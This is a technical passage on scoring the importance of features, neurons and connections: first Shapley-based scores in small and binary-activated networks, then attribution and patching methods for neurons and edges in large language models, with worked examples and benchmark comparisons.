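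Scores at all three levels must also use the same reference. This is easy to get wrong when the reference is an average. For a dataset of (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0), the average activation of h2 is 0.5, but h2 is 0 at the average input, (1, 1, 0.5). The score of h2 at (1, 1, 1) is −1 with a reference of 0.5 and −2 with a reference of 0. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) warns against using a single average input as the reference for non-linear models. It is safer to compute the scores against many examples in turn and average the results, which makes each neuron's reference its average activation.

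### Absolute values and cancellation

The absolute scores of the two connections from x1 add up to 3, but the feature score of x1 is 1. The other inputs score 1 either way, so x1 ties with them on feature scores but matters three times as much when absolute connection scores are added. In general, |a + b| is never larger than |a| + |b|, and the two are equal only if a and b do not have opposite signs. The column totals in this example are 3 and 2 either way because no column contains scores with opposite signs.

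The feature score of x1, which is 1, measures its net effect, while its absolute total of 3 measures how much influence flows through it. The absolute total depends partly on how the network is built. Adding two identical neurons ReLU(x2) with output weights of 5 and −5 leaves y unchanged for every input, and the feature score of x2 stays at 1, but its absolute total rises from 1 to 11.

Absolute values are hard to avoid in global scores. If the reference is the dataset itself, each feature's signed Shapley values average to exactly zero over that dataset, so a plain average would make every feature look unimportant. The values cancel because each pair of examples enters the average twice, once with each example as the reference, and the two scores are equal and opposite.

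Averaging absolute values fixes this, although *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) calls it a heuristic use of SHAP. Averaging also avoids judging a feature by a single example. For the function cos(2πx1) + sin(2πx2), the score of x1 is 0 at x1 = ¼, but x1 matters at other values. *InstaSHAP* (2025) uses this example to argue that a feature is globally unimportant only if its scores are zero everywhere, and proposes using the variance of the scores to test for this.

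However, taking the absolute value of a feature score doesn't undo cancellation between the terms summed to get it. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, give the example x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, with standardized features that have a correlation of 0.3. At (1, −0.7), the feature x1 scores 0 because its own effect, 0.4, cancels its half of the interaction, −0.4. They suggest taking the absolute value of each effect and interaction before adding them up.

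That is similar to adding up absolute connection scores, but has the advantage that the effects and interactions depend only on the function and the data, so a cancelling pair of neurons does not change them. Connection scores are more useful for finding where inside the network the opposing effects arise.

### Binary activated networks

Leblanc and Germain worked out all three levels of score for networks that use step functions instead of ReLU. Each hidden neuron compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold and outputs +1 or −1, and the output layer adds up the results. In an equivalent form that is easier to read, the neuron outputs 1 when the sum passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. The step c is then the amount the neuron adds to the prediction when it outputs 1, which is twice the output weight of the ±1 version.

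A step function has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so ordinary gradient training does not work. Leblanc and Germain's training method, BGN, adds one neuron at a time:

1. Fit a linear model to the current errors, using a penalty (Lasso) that sets most weights to zero. This gives the neuron's incoming weights.
2. Sort the examples by their weighted sums and choose the threshold that best separates low errors from high ones, meaning that the errors vary least within the two groups.
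3. Set the step to the difference between the average errors of the two groups.
4. Subtract the new neuron's contribution from the errors and repeat.

Training stops when the error on separate validation data no longer improves. The method also retries earlier neurons, because a later neuron can make them redundant. Gradients are zero at almost every input, so they are useless as importance scores here too. Shapley values are a natural choice instead.

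On three of seven regression datasets, BGN had a lower test error than five other methods for training networks with binary activations or weights. On two of those three, housing and diabetes, all the competitors did surprisingly badly despite extensive tuning, so the size of BGN's lead there is not very informative. BGN has a clearer advantage in network size, since it used 3 to 6 neurons on three of the seven datasets, while the competitors used 100 to 1,000 per layer.

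### Scoring one neuron at a time

An exact Shapley calculation for d features normally covers 2ᵈ subsets. Leblanc and Germain reduce this in two steps.

The first step uses additivity. With the output written as b + Σₖ cₖ·hₖ(x), the score of feature i is

φᵢ(y) = Σₖ cₖ·φᵢ(hₖ)

so each neuron can be scored as if it were a model of its own. The second step removes the features that do not feed the neuron. Such a feature never changes hₖ, so it scores 0. Taking it out of a random order leaves the other features in a random order, which means that their scores do not change either. A neuron with s inputs therefore needs only 2ˢ subsets.

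With 20 features, a full calculation covers about a million subsets, but it covers only four per neuron if each neuron has two inputs, the limit in Leblanc and Germain's main experiments. They give the amount of computation for a dataset of m examples as m²·d·d₁·2ˢ, where d₁ is the number of hidden neurons and s is the largest number of inputs to any of them. The factor is m² because every example serves as a reference for every other. Their housing data has 20,640 examples, which makes about 426 million pairs, so it is sensible to use a random sample of references instead.

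The argument holds for ReLU and any other activation function, not just step functions, as long as the output is a weighted sum and each neuron has few inputs. Hiabu and colleagues use the same idea for decision trees. If one tree uses two features and another uses three different ones, explaining the trees separately takes 10 averages instead of 31. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021) applies the idea by building networks from small units. The hidden units typically have two to four inputs, according to Chen and colleagues, and the scores are exact if there is one hidden layer.

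Both conditions are needed. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) report in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* that exact SHAP is intractable even for a single neuron with an S-shaped activation function and many binary inputs. They also prove that it is hard for binarized networks with one hidden layer, but tractable if the layers are narrow. The output of those networks is itself a threshold, so it does not split into a sum over neurons. For networks that meet neither condition, *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes lower and upper bounds that tighten until they reach the exact value. The search is still exponential, so the method suits checking estimates on fairly small problems.

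### The connection matrix

Leblanc and Germain's Algorithm 2 returns a matrix R with one row per feature and one column per hidden neuron. Each entry rᵢₖ is a global connection score. The calculation for feature i and neuron k, which has s inputs, is:

1. For every subset Q of the neuron's other inputs, compute the weight W(Q) = |Q|!·(s − |Q| − 1)! / s!.
2. For an example x and a reference x′, fix the features in Q at their values in x and take all other values from x′. Record how much hₖ changes when feature i also switches to its value in x.
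3. Average the change over the references, multiply it by W(Q), and add up the results over all subsets. Multiplying by cₖ gives the signed score of the connection for x.
4. Average the absolute value of that score over all examples.

This version differs from the printed algorithm, which contains several slips:

- It compares the subset Q∖{i} with Q. These are the same set, because Q never contains i, so every score would be zero. The comparison should be between Q∪{i} and Q.
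- It adds up m² pairs of examples but divides by m, which makes every score m times too large without changing the ranking.
- It takes the absolute value of each single change before averaging. This can only raise a score, and it no longer gives the mean absolute SHAP value that the text describes.
- The closed formula for the weights leaves out one feature. It gives a neuron with a single input a weight of ½ instead of 1. For a neuron with two inputs, the weights are ⅓ and ⅙ instead of ½ and ½. The formula that sums over sets, printed just before it, is correct and reduces to W(Q).

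These may be errors in print only, but anyone who programs the method from the paper should correct them.

### Neuron scores from the output layer

The neuron scores come from a separate, much simpler calculation. Leblanc and Germain treat the activations of the hidden neurons as the features of a linear model, namely the output layer. For a linear model, the Shapley value is the weight times the distance from the average, so neuron k scores

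cₖ·(hₖ(x) − average of hₖ)

Suppose the neuron fires for a share p of the examples. Its average is then p. It scores c·(1 − p) when it fires and −c·p when it does not, and the mean absolute value is

|c|·[p·(1 − p) + (1 − p)·p] = |c|·2p(1 − p)

The factor 2p(1 − p) is largest, at ½, when the neuron fires half the time. It is zero when the neuron always or never fires, because the neuron then acts as a constant. Computing the score requires only the step and the firing rate, not subsets or pairs of examples.

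### The housing model

The full equation of Leblanc and Germain's housing network makes a good test. Its inputs are the median income in a block (in thousands of dollars), the median age of its houses and its total number of bedrooms, and the price is in hundreds of thousands of dollars:

```
price = 1.00
      + 1.27 if income > 65.46
      + 1.01 if 0.59·age + income > 63.56
      + 0.60 if income > 28.20
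      + 0.36 if bedrooms > 622
      + 0.27 if age > 20
```

The only neuron with two inputs takes income and bedrooms according to the text accompanying the model, but income and age according to the equation. The calculations below use the equation.

The network is about as accurate as a regression tree of depth three, with a mean squared error of 0.636 against 0.641. Its typical error is about $80,000. A BGN network with 158 neurons halved the squared error, but it is too large to read at a glance.

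The neuron scores depend on how often each threshold is passed. Suppose income is 20 in 30% of blocks, 45 in 60% and 80 in 10%. Suppose also that houses are 10 years old in 20% of blocks and 40 years old in the rest, independently of income, and that 30% of blocks have more than 622 bedrooms. These invented figures are enough to compare the scores.

| Condition | Step | Firing rate | Neuron score |
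|---|---|---|---|
| Income > 65.46 | 1.27 | 0.10 | 0.229 |
| 0.59·age + income > 63.56 | 1.01 | 0.58 | 0.492 |
| Income > 28.20 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.252 |
| Bedrooms > 622 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.151 |
| Age > 20 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.086 |

The neuron with the largest step ranks only third. Its step of 1.27 is more than twice the step of 0.60, but it applies to 10% of the blocks, while the smaller step separates 70% of the blocks from the other 30%. Ranking the neurons by the coefficients in the equation would therefore give the wrong order.

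### Do the connection scores add up to the feature score?

Leblanc and Germain state that the importance of a feature is the sum of its row in R. The two neurons that depend on income alone are enough to show that this is not generally true of mean absolute scores. Each has a single input, so its connection score equals its neuron score, and the two add up to 0.48. The signed contributions to the feature score of income are:

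| Income | Share of blocks | From the step of 1.27 | From the step of 0.60 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | −0.127 | −0.420 | −0.547 |
| 45 | 60% | −0.127 | +0.180 | +0.053 |
| 80 | 10% | +1.143 | +0.180 | +1.323 |
| Mean absolute value | | 0.229 | 0.252 | 0.328 |

The feature's own score from these two neurons is 0.33, so the sum of the connection scores is almost 50% larger. The difference comes entirely from the middle group, where the two neurons' contributions partly cancel. An income of 45 is above the lower threshold, which raises the prediction relative to the average, but below the higher one, which lowers it. The contributions have opposite signs even though both steps are positive, because the scores are measured from the average.

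The same happens in a column when a neuron has two inputs. The neuron for age and income fires if income is 80, or if income is 45 and the houses are 40 years old. In a block with an income of 20 and old houses, the neuron is off. Income changes the neuron's activation by 0 − 0.58 = −0.58 if it is added first. If it is added after age, the change is 0 − 0.7 = −0.7, because the neuron fires in 70% of blocks with old houses. Income's score is the average of these changes, −0.64. Age changes the activation by 0.7 − 0.58 = 0.12 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second, so its score is +0.06.

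The signed scores add up correctly, to −0.58. In absolute terms they add up to 0.70. Repeating the calculation for all six combinations of income and age, and multiplying by the step of 1.01, completes the table:

| | Income > 65.46 | 0.59·age + income > 63.56 | Income > 28.20 | Bedrooms > 622 | Age > 20 | Row total | Feature score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.229 | 0.351 | 0.252 | | | 0.832 | 0.680 |
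| Age | | 0.194 | | | 0.086 | 0.280 | 0.280 |
| Bedrooms | | | | 0.151 | | 0.151 | 0.151 |
| Column total | 0.229 | 0.545 | 0.252 | 0.151 | 0.086 | 1.264 | |
| Neuron score | 0.229 | 0.492 | 0.252 | 0.151 | 0.086 | | |

The totals match the feature and neuron scores wherever nothing cancels. A column with a single input always matches its neuron score. The row for age also matches, because old houses raise the prediction through both neurons and new houses lower it through both. The totals for the income row and the two-input column are too large because some contributions cancel. In general, a total of mean absolute connection scores is an upper limit for the feature or neuron score, not an estimate of it.

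Taking absolute values before averaging, as in the printed algorithm, widens the gap. The score of the link from income to the two-input neuron rises from 0.351 to 0.376, and the column total rises from 0.545 to 0.570.

The entries of R are still sound connection scores once the errors are corrected, and the gap between a row total and the feature score shows how much the feature's signed connection scores cancel each other out. But the feature scores need a separate calculation, which adds up the signed connection scores for each example before taking the absolute value and averaging across examples.

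### Scores based on variance

Sudjianto, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Linear Iterative Feature Embedding*, measure the importance of neurons by how much their contributions vary. Their method, LIFE, trains many narrow ReLU networks on overlapping parts of the data and joins their neurons into one wide hidden layer with a linear output. The score of neuron k is

std(cₖ·hₖ) / std(f)

where std is the standard deviation over the dataset and f is the prediction.

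LIFE's measure is closely related to Leblanc and Germain's neuron score. *CIMLA* (2023) points out that for a linear model, the root-mean-square of a feature's Shapley values is the absolute value of its weight times the feature's standard deviation. Applied to the output layer, this is LIFE's measure before the division by std(f). Both methods therefore summarise the same signed scores, LIFE by their root-mean-square and Leblanc and Germain's by their mean absolute value.

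The choice of summary statistic can change how neurons rank. In the housing model, the neuron with a step of 1.27 has a standard deviation of 0.381, compared with 0.275 for the neuron with a step of 0.60. Their order is the opposite under mean absolute values, because the standard deviation squares the effects and so gives more weight to rare, large ones. Mean absolute values are better for describing a typical prediction, and standard deviations are better for finding neurons that occasionally make a big difference.

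To score the connections, Sudjianto and colleagues multiply the neuron's signed measure by the incoming weight:

wᵢₖ·cₖ·std(hₖ) / std(f)

This step is weaker because the result changes under rescaling. If a ReLU neuron's incoming weights grow tenfold, so do its connection scores. The scores can therefore be used only to compare connections into the same neuron.

The formula also does not account for how much the inputs vary. In the dataset of (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0), only x3 changes, yet x1→h2 scores −1 and x3→h2 scores −3. A simple fix is to divide the neuron score among the inputs in proportion to |wᵢₖ|·std(xᵢ). The result does not change under rescaling, and x1 then scores 0. However, this still divides the score according to the weights, as Garson's method does, and does not account for thresholds.

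In a network trained on a dataset of about 17,000 hourly bike rentals, only 13 of the 116 hidden neurons scored more than 2% of the highest score on LIFE's neuron measure. A heat map of connection scores, with neurons along one side and the nine inputs along the other, was darkest in the rows for the hour and for working days. The grid is easier to read than a diagram with about a thousand lines, and sorting the neurons by score puts the few that matter together. Because of the rescaling problem, the colours are comparable only within a neuron unless the scores have been corrected.

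### Global scores that add up

Some methods define a neuron's score as a sum of connection scores. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) have a trained curve instead of a weight on every connection, and their neurons add up their inputs. *KAN 2.0* (2024) scores a KAN's connections and neurons backwards from the output. A connection's score is the score of the neuron it feeds, multiplied by the standard deviation of the connection's output and divided by that of the neuron's output. A neuron's score is the sum of its outgoing connections' scores.

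The scores of a neuron's incoming connections need not add up to the neuron's own score. If two independent connections have standard deviations of 3 and 4, their sum has a standard deviation of 5, so they receive 3/5 and 4/5 of the neuron's score, or 140% in total. *Explainable fault and severity classification for rolling element bearings using Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2024) divides by the sum of the connections' standard deviations instead, which gives 3/7 and 4/7. The connection scores then always add up to the neuron's score, but they have no signs, so connections with opposing effects still look as if they support each other.

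Passing the scores back from the output improves on the earlier practice for KANs, which was to score each connection by its own activity. For example, the four inputs to the function (x1² + x2²)² + (x3² + x4²)² are equally important. In a trained network, the older method ranked x3 and x4 above x1 and x2, while the newer method scored all four alike.

For networks with a linear output, covariance gives a global table in which every total agrees. Let φᵢₖ(x) be the signed Shapley value of a connection for example x, with the dataset as the reference. Its global score is

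gᵢₖ = Cov(φᵢₖ, f) / Var(f)

The covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances, so each row adds up to a feature's score, each column adds up to a neuron's score, and the whole table adds up to 1. A negative score means the part tends to move against the prediction. If the housing model contained only its two neurons for income alone, they would score 0.63 and 0.37.

These scores divide up the variance of the predictions, so they measure something narrower than mean absolute scores do. A part whose contributions are large but unrelated to the overall prediction can score close to zero. These scores are a good choice when the totals must add up, but mean absolute scores are better when the size of the effects matters more.

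### Drawing and captioning a diagram

Leblanc and Germain show the connection, neuron and feature scores in one drawing of the housing network. The feature and neuron scores appear above the circles in descending order, as shares of their respective totals. Each line's darkness shows the connection's share within the neuron it feeds.

That last choice can mislead, because if a neuron has only one incoming connection, that connection's share is always 100%. With the invented housing data, the line from bedrooms would be fully black with a score of 0.151, while the line from income to the two-input neuron would be lighter despite its higher score of 0.351. Shares within neurons are worth showing, but line darkness should use one scale for the whole diagram.

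*Many-body mobility edges in one dimension* (2026) shows a better way to draw the lines. Its diagram of a small KAN uses one transparency scale throughout, shows connections with scores below 0.03 as dashed lines, and comes with a table of every score. The scale is a tanh curve, which flattens at the top. Scores of 2 and 3 would be drawn at 96% and more than 99% of full darkness, so readers need the table to tell large scores apart.

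A few rules prevent most misreadings:

- Print the score on each line if there are few enough of them, and otherwise add a table or replace the diagram with a heat map.
- Use colour for the sign and darkness for the size. If the scores are absolute values, use a single colour.
- Draw a weak connection differently from a missing one, and give the cutoff.
- Write each neuron's condition or formula beside it, since a score alone does not tell the reader what the neuron responds to.
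- Compute the feature and neuron scores separately when the scores are absolute, and do not present the connections as parts of them.
- Name the target, the reference, the examples, the scoring method and any normalization in the caption.

For the example network, a complete diagram needs only four lines:

```
x1 (+1) ──── +2 ───▶ h1 (+3) ───▶ y
x2 (+1) ──── +1 ───▶ h1
x1      ──── −1 ───▶ h2 (−2) ───▶ y
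x3 (−1) ──── −1 ───▶ h2
```

Its caption could read: "Shapley values for the output y = 1 at input (1, 1, 1), with reference (0, 0, 0) and the inputs as players. Numbers in brackets are feature and neuron scores. Signed connection scores add up to both the feature scores and the neuron scores." For the housing model, the last sentence would have to change to "Scores are mean absolute values over all blocks, in hundreds of thousands of dollars. Connection scores may add up to more than the feature and neuron scores, because opposing effects cancel."

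## Scoring neurons and connections in large language models

Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized language model, has 458,752 hidden neurons, so it is impractical to remove each one in turn or print a table with a column for each. To score neurons and connections at this scale, researchers adapt the removal, gradient and relevance methods already described to suit how these models pass information from layer to layer.

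### The residual stream and its edges

A language model splits text into tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer adds two things to this list. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens, and a block of hidden neurons, called an MLP, adds the result of a calculation on the current token. In the notation of Arora and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer i is

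r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where a⁽ⁱ⁾ comes from attention and m⁽ⁱ⁾ from the MLP. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a number for every possible next token, called a logit. A higher logit means a more probable token.

Since every layer takes the whole running sum as input, each component can affect every later one. A neuron's incoming weights connect it to positions in the stream, where the contributions of all earlier components are mixed, so a single weight does not identify a source. In this field, a connection usually means an edge, which is the contribution of one component to the input of a later one. 1,000 neurons in different layers have up to 499,500 edges. A small set of components and edges that reproduces some behavior is called a circuit.

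A neuron also has a separate activation at every token. Researchers often treat these as separate units, which multiplies the number of scores again.

### Activation patching

Activation patching scores a component by copying its activation from one prompt into another. The two prompts should differ only in what the analyst wants to explain. For example, the original prompt could be the earlier unfinished sentence in which Mary gives the apple to John, and in the counterfactual, John could be the giver. The target is the logit for "John" minus the logit for "Mary".

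1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the target.
2. Run it on the counterfactual and store all the activations.
3. Run the original again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored one and recompute everything that follows.
4. Subtract the new target from the first one. Repeat for other components, and average each score over many pairs of prompts.

To score an edge, step 3 changes only what the source contributes to one receiver. All other receivers still get the original contribution.

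This is a removal score in which a component's activation is replaced with its value from a matched prompt, so it doesn't reflect whatever the two prompts have in common, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. Scoring every neuron of Llama-3.1-8B at one token position on 100 pairs of prompts would take about 46 million runs of the model.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all these scores at once, by the same reasoning as the earlier gradient estimate of a removal. Let a be a component's original activation, a′ its counterfactual activation, and F the target. If F changes at a constant rate between the two, the patching score is

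F(a) − F(a′) ≈ (a − a′) · ∂F/∂a

For a component that outputs several numbers, the products are added up. With a′ = 0, this is gradient × activation.

An edge from u to v works the same way. The input of v is a sum, so patching the edge changes that input, sᵥ, by exactly u′ − u. The estimate is

score(u→v) ≈ (u − u′) · ∂F/∂sᵥ

where the gradient includes only effects that pass through v. Every edge into v uses the same gradient. Two forward passes and one backward pass are therefore enough for all components and all edges.

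The estimate is wrong for x3→h2 in the example network, as it was for removal. With (1, 1, 1) as the original input and (1, 1, 0) as the counterfactual, the edge's estimate is 3 × (−2) = −6, but its actual patching score is −2.

### Integrated gradients and relevance rules

EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages the gradient over m inputs between the counterfactual x′ and the original x:

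score(u→v) ≈ (u − u′) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂F/∂sᵥ, measured at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) for k = 1, …, m

Words cannot be blended, so the method blends the lists of numbers that represent them. In the example network, h2 is on for the last third of the path, so with enough steps the score of x3→h2 becomes −6 × ⅓ = −2. Using m steps takes about m forward and m backward passes, and common choices for m are 5 and 10.

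Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the single backward pass but change what happens in it. The score is (a − a′) · ρ, where ρ is a gradient modified by layer-wise relevance propagation. The main changes are:

- **Normalization:** these layers divide the stream by a measure of its overall size, and RelP treats the divisor as a constant.
- **Activation functions:** a smooth function such as SiLU multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1, and RelP treats the factor as a constant.
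- **Attention:** RelP treats the weights that determine how much each token matters as constants.
- **Gates:** where the model multiplies two signals, RelP halves the gradient. If the signals are 2 and 3, gradient × activation would credit each with the full product of 6, while RelP credits each with 3.

RelP takes two forward passes and one backward pass, like attribution patching. To see why normalization matters, suppose the stream contains two numbers, r₁ = 3 and r₂ = 1, and the output is r₁ after normalization:

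y = r₁ / √((r₁² + r₂²)/2)

The table compares the methods on this case and on the edge from the example network.

| Patch | Actual score | One gradient | Integrated gradients | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3→h2, with x3 going from 1 to 0 | −2 | −6 | −2 | −6 |
| r₁ from 3 to 0 | 1.34 | 0.13 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| r₁ from 3 to 1 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.89 |

In the second row, the plain gradient gives a tenth of the right answer. Near r₁ = 3, a small change in r₁ also changes the divisor, and the two effects almost cancel. RelP corrects this by holding the divisor fixed. Its estimate is exact when r₁ falls to zero but too high when r₁ falls only to 1. RelP does not help with x3→h2, because an active ReLU neuron passes on its sum unchanged, so there is nothing to hold fixed.

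Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured how well each estimate matched activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about Mary and John. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP did better across eight models, though its gains were smaller for attention outputs. These scores were for outputs of whole blocks, so the test does not show how accurate RelP is for single neurons.

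### Edges between neurons

Arora and colleagues used RelP to score edges between single neurons. They first computed how much a source neuron s contributes to the activation of a target neuron t, then scaled the result by the target's own score:

flow(s→t) = [ RelP(s→t) / activation of t ] · RelP(t)

A source can affect t directly or through neurons in the layers between them. Blocking gradients through the intermediate MLPs excludes the paths through those neurons, so the score measures the direct effect.

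The researchers tested the scores on sentences where the verb has to agree with its subject, starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons. They measured faithfulness as

(target for the circuit − target with everything removed) / (target for the full model − target with everything removed)

so that a value of 1 means the circuit fully preserves the target. RelP's direct effects did better than its total effects and better than integrated gradients with 10 steps. They reached over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges, which is still far too many to read.

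Case studies therefore involve much selection by hand. To study how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct finds the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues scored its neurons and picked 23 with meaningful descriptions from the 257 with high scores. They sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or suppressing any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Across 50 similar questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron usually made the model name the state instead of its capital.

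### Screening first, patching afterwards

A sensible compromise is to use gradients to narrow down the candidates and then patch those exactly. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, did this for arithmetic in three Llama models. In each layer of Llama-3-8B from the 16th onwards, they used attribution patching to select 2,000 of the 14,336 neurons, then reranked those with activation patching and kept the top 200. This avoids about 86% of the runs needed to patch every neuron exactly.

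Some neurons ranked highly whether a calculation appeared as symbols, Python code or a word problem. When the model got a calculation right in one format but wrong in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run usually corrected the answer. For addition and subtraction, it did so in more than 97% of cases.

This procedure can miss a neuron with a saturated effect by dropping it in the first stage. Integrated gradients reduce that risk. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) used them in *Induction Meets Biology* to score neurons in ESM-3, a model trained on protein sequences. Keeping about 3% of the neurons in each MLP of a circuit preserved almost all of the circuit's performance at completing repeated segments. Ranking groups of neurons this way is also safer than relying on the score of any single neuron, whose effect can be smaller than rounding errors.

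### Groups of neurons that work together

The studies above start from a task that someone has chosen. Shilov and colleagues, in work from November 2026, instead searched ten million prompts for groups of neurons that repeatedly matter together in Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each neuron at the last token of a prompt as

| activation × gradient of log p |

where p is the probability of the model's top prediction. As a check, they compared the scores with neurons that other researchers had already linked to addition. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in the relevant layer included 17 of 28 known neurons for plain sums and 14 of 15 for questions about weekdays.

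They then built the groups in three steps:

1. For each prompt, keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.
2. Link two neurons if they appear together much more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
3. Use a standard algorithm for finding communities in networks to divide the linked neurons into groups, at six levels of fineness. Set aside 17 neurons that score highly on almost any text, and keep groups of up to 128.

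The causal tests used new prompts and set neurons to zero. They measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. A group had to pass all three tests in the same set of layers:

- Removing the group changes the predictions a lot (at least 0.7).
- Removing all the neurons in those layers, except the always-active ones, also changes them a lot (at least 0.7).
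- Removing all the neurons except the group and the always-active ones changes them little (at most 0.2).

The second test excludes layers that hardly matter for the prompt, where any group would appear to be sufficient.

One group of six neurons makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". On a random sample of prompts ending in "an", removing these six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six, plus four always-active neurons, out of the 86,016 in the six layers gave a median divergence of 0.053.

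Like the redundant pair, the six neurons compensate for one another, and removing any one of them had almost no effect. Other groups depend on one member. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Groups of this kind explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts, and of at least 12 layers on 3.3%, so most of the model's behavior remains unexplained. The groups also tend to have simple functions. An automated classifier put 42.3% of them under common phrases and 3.7% under retrieval and computation. The method covers only the last token, so it misses neurons that act earlier in the prompt.

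### Eight scores and a shuffled control

The table gives the full results of the comparison mentioned earlier, as the share of test prompts that the first 10,000 groups explained. Shilov and colleagues repeated the search with eight scores, using one million prompts to build the groups.

| Score used to choose neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient, for the top prediction | 9.94% |
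| Standardized activation × gradient, for the top prediction | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient, for the actual next token | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient, for the gap between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × size of the outgoing weights | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardized activation alone | 2.53% |
| Control: groups with shuffled members | 2.91% |

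Including the gradient matters far more than the choice of target. The best target's small lead over the other two is unsurprising, because that target is the closest to what the causal tests measure.

The control is stricter than picking neurons completely at random. It takes groups that had worked with the best score, gradient × activation, and exchanges their members within each layer, so it contains only neurons that this score had already selected. Scores based on activation alone did about as well as the control, so they might still do better than random neurons.

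### NEAT

Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, score neurons for a concept, such as hate speech, instead of a single prediction. Their method needs a set of example sentences and a list of words that represent the concept:

1. Run the sentences through the model and average the final layer's output over all tokens and sentences. The result is the concept vector.
2. Feed the concept vector into the model as if it were a token.
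3. For each neuron, remove its contribution to its layer's output, and convert that output directly into word probabilities, skipping the later layers.
4. Add up the absolute changes in log-probability over the listed words:

E = Σₜ | log p(t without the neuron) − log p(t) |

This takes one calculation per neuron instead of one per neuron for each sentence. However, the model never receives such an averaged vector in normal use, and step 3 ignores any effect a neuron has through later layers.

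Kavuri and colleagues compared NEAT with seven baselines on GPT-2 Large. For each method, they removed the ten highest-scoring neurons and measured the probability of the correct last token in ten hateful sentences. A lower probability means the removal did more damage.

| Score used to choose neurons | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|
| NEAT | 0.000005 |
| Activation | 0.007 |
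| Activation divided by the rank of the target token | 0.007 |
| Effect of removal, measured on one sentence | 0.100 |
| Activation × size of the outgoing weights | 0.396 |
| Log-probability from the neuron's output alone | 0.853 |
| Probability added by the neuron's output | 0.853 |
| Size of the outgoing weights | 0.987 |

NEAT clearly finds neurons whose removal is destructive, but this is weak evidence that they represent hate. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so guessing at random would give the correct one a probability of 0.00002, about four times what the damaged model gave it. The removal may have broken the model for all text, and the comparison includes no neutral sentences to check this. The last token was also almost certain before the removal, judging by the 0.987 in the bottom row, so it was probably often something predictable like punctuation.

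The advantage over single-sentence removal is also less impressive than the averages suggest. One unaffected sentence and nine ruined ones would produce an average of 0.100 over ten sentences, and the other reported averages fit that pattern.

The experiments on gender are more convincing, because the effects went in opposite directions. Each neuron's score was its effect on male words minus its effect on female words, or the reverse. Removing 11 "male" neurons reduced the model's accuracy at identifying men from short biographies from 98% to 5%, while its accuracy for women rose from 95% to 99%. Removing 11 "female" neurons reduced accuracy for women to 3% and left accuracy for men at about 97%. Each group of neurons evidently pushes the model towards words of one gender.

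In a third test, the model originally preferred the stereotyped sentence in 61.3% of 561 pairs from an Indian dataset. Removing either set of 11 neurons lowered this to about 50%. That could mean less bias, but a model choosing at random would get the same result.

### Results on shared benchmarks

Most papers test scores on their own tasks, which makes their results hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One part of the benchmark keeps the components or edges that a method ranks highest, replaces the rest with counterfactual values, and averages faithfulness over circuits of different sizes. In April 2025, attribution methods and learned masks did best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both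 worked well in a later competition on the benchmark.

*Matryoshka attribution*, by Arora and colleagues, presents a learned ranking called MAttr. As of September 2026, it has the highest score on the official leaderboard for edges, at 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. On the public test set, it beat EAP-IG by an average of 4.93 and won on all 12 combinations of model and task.

MAttr gives each component an adjustable score S, initially zero, and trains these scores while the model's weights stay fixed. At each step it picks a random number k of components to keep and blends every component's original and counterfactual activations. The share of the original is

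α = σ(S + cₖ)

where σ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1 and cₖ makes the shares add up to k. The program then adjusts the scores to improve the target. With plain gradient descent, the first step is, on average, a version of integrated gradients that gives more weight to the middle of the path. Later steps take into account which other components are already in the circuit.

The same paper compares many methods at scoring whole components, meaning attention heads and MLP blocks. These are averages over the 12 combinations on validation data:

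| Method | Backward passes per task | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching (one gradient) | 100–1,000 | 0.46 |
| RelP | 100–1,000 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 500–5,000 | 0.82 |
| Conductance | 500–5,000 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1,000–10,000 | 1.30 |
| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 3,000–30,000 | 1.29 |
| AttnLRP | 100–1,000 | 1.32 |
| Learned mask (DBM) | 3,000 | 1.48 |
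| MAttr | 500 | 2.06 |

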